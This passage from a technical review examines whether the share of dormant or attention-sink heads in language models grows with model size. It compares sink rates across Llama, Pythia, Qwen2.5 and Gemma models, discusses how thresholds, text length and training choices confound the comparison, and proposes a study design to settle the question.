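The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model but the same number that are not strong sinks, so in effect all the additional heads are strong sinks. The over-mixing theory would predict this if each layer could tolerate only a fixed amount of mixing. The 405B model fits less neatly, because the number of heads per layer that are not strong sinks rises to 28. The share of strong sinks also levels off, rising by 27.5 percentage points from 8B to 70B but only 4.8 from 70B to 405B, although the total number of heads more than triples between the two larger models.

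Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B is on the start token in a typical prompt. Their table instead reports the share of heads whose scores are above the threshold. If 78% of heads have scores of at least 0.8, the average attention on the start token is at least 62%, but we can't tell from the table whether it is close to 80%.

The comparison covers only three models, and their depth, width and number of heads all increase together. The models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Every layer has eight sets regardless of model size, so each set serves 4 heads in the 8B model, 8 in the 70B model and 16 in the 405B model. Heads that share a key for the start token may be more likely to become sinks together. The rise could therefore come from more layers, more heads or more sharing, and the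 theory predicts only the first two.

### Families that show little or no rise

Gu and colleagues measured sink rates in five model families, with a threshold of 0.3. They found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which is about 30,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. In the main text, they report that Pythia, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, is the only family in which larger models tend to have more obvious sinks. In an appendix, however, they write that sinks grow with size within each family.

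Llama 2 doesn't fit the appendix's claim. Its sink rate falls slightly with size, from 92.47% at 7B to 91.69% at 13B, and the chat versions' rate falls from 92.88% to 90.94%. The listed Llama 3 models are all 8B, so they can't show a trend with size. Pythia is probably the most informative of the five families, because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order.

Sink strength can differ more between model families than between model sizes. OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size, although the two families perform about equally well on HellaSwag. Families also differ in context length. GPT-2 was trained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens and Llama 2 on texts of up to 4,096, so the gap between GPT-2 XL (77.00%) and Llama 2 7B (92.47%) combines the effects of size and context length. Both should matter according to the over-mixing theory.

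Jamba, which mixes attention layers with Mamba layers, complicates the idea that sinks depend on depth. Only 4 of its 32 layers use attention, but Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of 88.48% and 87.88% in two versions. A high sink rate therefore doesn't require many attention layers. The result doesn't rule out a dependence on depth, because Mamba layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so tokens can still mix in the other 28 layers.

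### Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the distributions of their 12 scores across five sizes of Qwen2.5. The distributions were very similar from 0.5B to 7B. At 14B, only the distributions of the two scores based on the average length of value vectors still resembled those of the smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn to specialise their heads in different ways.

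A simpler explanation for part of this difference is that the sink token is the second token in Qwen2.5 7B and the first in Qwen2.5 14B. That would change a first-token score sharply even if the same share of heads were idle. The evidence for the shift also comes from a single model, and the Qwen developers have not published how many tokens each size was trained on.

The silencing test shows no clear trend either. The table shows the largest share of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could silence while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The first column of results uses the first-token score, and the others use the best of the remaining scores on each benchmark.

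| Model | MMLU, first-token score | MMLU, best other score | PIQA, best other score | WinoGrande, best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.43% | 14.42% | 18.36% | 11.35% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.55% | 7.49% | 21.32% | 12.68% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.67% | 8.78% | 21.42% | 10.32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% | 28.66% | 15.69% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% | 26.12% | 10.25% |

The share of heads a model can do without mostly rises with size on PIQA but not on WinoGrande, and on MMLU it was largest for the smallest model. A researcher who tested only on PIQA might therefore reach the opposite conclusion about size and dormancy from one who tested only on MMLU.

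Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers tried only seven thresholds per score, flagging from 0% to 30% of heads in steps of five percentage points, so the gap between 7.54% and 9.88% is less than one step. PIQA has about 1,800 test questions, so a 1% limit on accuracy loss allows a net loss of only about 18 correct answers. The rise from 18% to 26% on PIQA could be real, but the evidence is weak without repeated measurements.

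### How the threshold can hide or reveal a trend

Different thresholds probably explain most of the gap between the sink rates reported for Llama 3 8B (99.02%) and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B (45.97%). The threshold was 0.3 for Llama 3 and 0.8 for Llama 3.1. Both measurements use 64-token texts, and Barbero and colleagues took their 170 texts from the dataset that Gu and colleagues published.

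| Threshold | Model | Texts | Share of heads above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Llama 3 8B | 64 tokens | 99.02% |
| 0.8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 tokens | 45.97% |
| 0.92 | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU questions | about 14% |

If the two models have similar scores, about 53% of heads score between 0.3 and 0.8, so the choice of threshold determines whether an increase with size is visible. At 0.3, one model already has a rate of 99%, so Llama 3.1 70B could be at most one point higher. At 0.8, there is plenty of room for an increase. Saturation may also explain why Llama 2 shows no increase between 7B and 13B, because both models are above 90%. It is a weaker explanation for the smaller GPT-2 models, since even the largest of them is at 77%.

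The two thresholds also require different amounts of dormancy. The head in the earlier example, which gives the sink 95% of its attention when dormant and none when active, exceeds 0.3 if it is dormant on about a third of tokens, but must be dormant on about 84% to exceed 0.8. The Llama 3.1 comparison therefore suggests that heads in the larger models attend mainly to the sink on more tokens, which is closer to the claim that dormancy grows with model size than a rise at 0.3 would be. Barbero and colleagues report only the 0.8 threshold for these three models, so it is unclear how much the trend depends on it.

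### How text length changes the result

A sink score also depends on the length of the text, and the effect is larger for some heads than others. Suppose the sink's logit exceeds that of every other token by a fixed amount. The weight on the sink falls as more tokens compete with it, and averaging over all positions gives these scores:

| Head | 64 tokens | 500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
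| Sink's logit is higher by 9 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Sink's logit is higher by 7 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Sink's logit is higher by 5 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| No sink, attention spread evenly | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the first three heads all count as strong sinks on 64 tokens, but only one does on 3,000. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in real models. The average sink score fell sharply as texts got longer, while heads averaging at least 0.6 declined more slowly and those averaging at least 0.8 declined slowest.

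Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a small fraction of heads in Qwen2.5 7B had first-token scores above 0.8 on educational web pages of up to 3,000 tokens, but essentially none did on MMLU, where a prompt with five worked examples is about 3,000 tokens long. They also scored the heads of OLMo-2 7B Instruct on three web pages. As each text grew longer, the first-token score flagged fewer heads, while the share flagged by the output score was noisy at first and then settled.

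The Llama 3.1 comparison used 64-token texts, which are so short that even fairly weak sinks can pass the threshold. If the larger models have higher sink logits, the gap between them and the 8B model could be wider on long texts. It could instead be narrower if heads in the larger models become active more often when there is more text.

### Other things that change along with size

Developers rarely change only a model's size. They may also change the learning rate, the number of training tokens and the treatment of the first token. Each of these can change the sink rate by as much as it differs between model sizes.

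In the 60-million-parameter models, Gu and colleagues found that increasing the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0008 raised the sink rate from 2.90% to 32.23% after the same number of steps. A slow learning rate with four times as many steps gave a sink rate of only 6.29% but the lowest loss of the group (3.67, compared with 3.70 at the fastest rate), so a model can predict text slightly better with far fewer sink heads. Sinks disappeared when the researchers greatly reduced the amount of training text.

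How developers pack documents together also affects the sink rate. Training texts often contain several short documents end to end, and some developers block attention between them. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with this blocking on 30 billion tokens. A model without start tokens in its training data had a sink rate of 28.23%. One trained with a start token before every document had a rate of 83.33% when the test text began with that token and 50.24% when it didn't. The losses were all 2.67 or 2.68. The sink rates of these equally sized models differ by more than those of Llama 3.1 8B and 405B.

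Chance can also have a large effect in small models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports three training runs that differed only in their random starting points. The share of attention on the first position was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. These models were roughly 10,000 times smaller than the 15-billion-parameter model used for comparison, and large models may vary less. But most comparisons between sizes use one trained model per size, so they can't show whether a difference of a few points is larger than the variation between runs.

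First-token scores may also miss more idle heads in large models than in small ones. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that secondary sinks, which form later in the text, were absent or very weak in small base models but appeared in some larger models, though not in all families. In most families, larger models had fewer types of secondary sink, grouped by the layer where a sink forms and how many layers it lasts.

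Newer architectures make comparisons even harder. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses a different sink measure for the GPT-OSS models, whose heads have a learned sink parameter. Plotting their first-token scores alongside those of Llama 3.1 would confuse differences in design with differences in size.

### Three shares that could grow

The claim that dormancy grows with size could mean that larger models have a larger share of sink heads, of heads with near-zero output, or of heads that researchers can remove with little loss in performance. The table shows how extensively researchers have compared each share across model sizes.

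| Share of heads | Models compared | Result | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink heads | Llama 3.1 from 8B to 405B, Pythia from 14M to 12B, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Rises in Llama 3.1 and Pythia, flat in Llama 2 | 405B |
| Low output on at least 95% of MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | 0.8% and 1.9% | 14B |
| Silenced input by input at little cost | Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B | No consistent trend | 14B |
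| Pruned by sink score | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | The larger model loses less | 12B |

Sink heads are the only part of the claim that has been compared across model sizes up to 70B. Research on other properties of models this large doesn't show whether dormancy grows with size. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that sinks appear together with first-token vectors of extremely large norm in the middle layers. This shows that sinks occur across this range, but not that their share grows with model size. The head collapse in Qwen3-Next-80B isn't enough to tell either, partly because that model uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token.

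The output score that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prefer has a weakness when comparing models of different sizes, because it is relative to the layer average. If every head in a larger model wrote half as much relative to the residual stream, the score wouldn't change, and the model would appear to have no more idle heads. The score can detect growing inequality between heads in a layer but not a general decline in how much they write, and the over-mixing theory allows for both.

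The Gemma 3 models are the best comparison of permanent pruning at two sizes. At a 12.5% pruning ratio, the 12B model lost much less of its GSM8K accuracy than the 4B model. At 25%, its perplexity on Wikipedia passages rose from 10.18 to 13.61, while the 4B model's rose from nearly the same starting point to 16.03. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* therefore provides some evidence that larger models can spare more heads, but it covers nothing larger than 12B and lists models of 70B and above as a gap. The result also doesn't show that the deleted heads were idle, since a larger model may have more heads that can compensate for the missing ones.

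OPT-66B is close in size to a 70B model and could lose about 70% of its heads on a given task, but Bansal and colleagues did not compare it with smaller OPT models. There is also evidence that heads in a large model resemble one another. *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses a few representative heads to guide which parts of a text the other heads attend to, and it more than doubled the speed at which Llama 3.1 70B processed 128,000-token texts while keeping its performance. In a separate test, the heads' attention still overlapped substantially after the researchers removed the sink tokens. Heads that attend to the same words may do similar work, so a larger model could have more removable heads because they duplicate one another, even if the share of idle heads stayed the same.

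### A study that could settle the question

To test whether dormancy grows with model size, researchers would need to experiment on both published models, which reach the relevant sizes but differ in too many ways besides size, and models trained for the purpose, which are easier to control but much smaller.

In the first set, one series would change only the number of layers, another only the number of heads (with the size of each head held constant), and a third only the length of the training texts. Every model would train on the same data, with the learning rate tuned at each size and at least three random starting points per setting. This is feasible at small scale. Barbero and colleagues report that training a 120-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens takes up to 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so four depths with three starting points each would take very roughly 12 chip-days.

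The second set would use Llama 3.1 at all three sizes and the whole Pythia family, and would measure the three shares on the same texts:

1. Collect the full distribution of sink scores at lengths such as 64, 500 and 3,000 tokens, so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold.
2. At every token, measure the vector that each head adds to the residual stream and divide its length by that of the residual-stream vector. Unlike the layer-relative score, this would detect a general decline in how much heads write.
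3. Silence the heads with the smallest outputs, replacing them with zeros in one test and with their average outputs in another. Silence the same share of randomly chosen heads for comparison.
4. Measure the increase in next-token loss separately on prose, code and maths, so that a head that is idle on one kind of text has a chance to become active on another.

If larger models have a greater share of heads with near-zero outputs on prose, code and maths alike, and silencing those heads harms performance less than silencing random ones, dormancy grows with size. If the share grows only on prose, the additional heads are probably specialised for code or maths. If sink scores rise while output norms stay the same, larger models have more heads that look dormant but still write substantial vectors.
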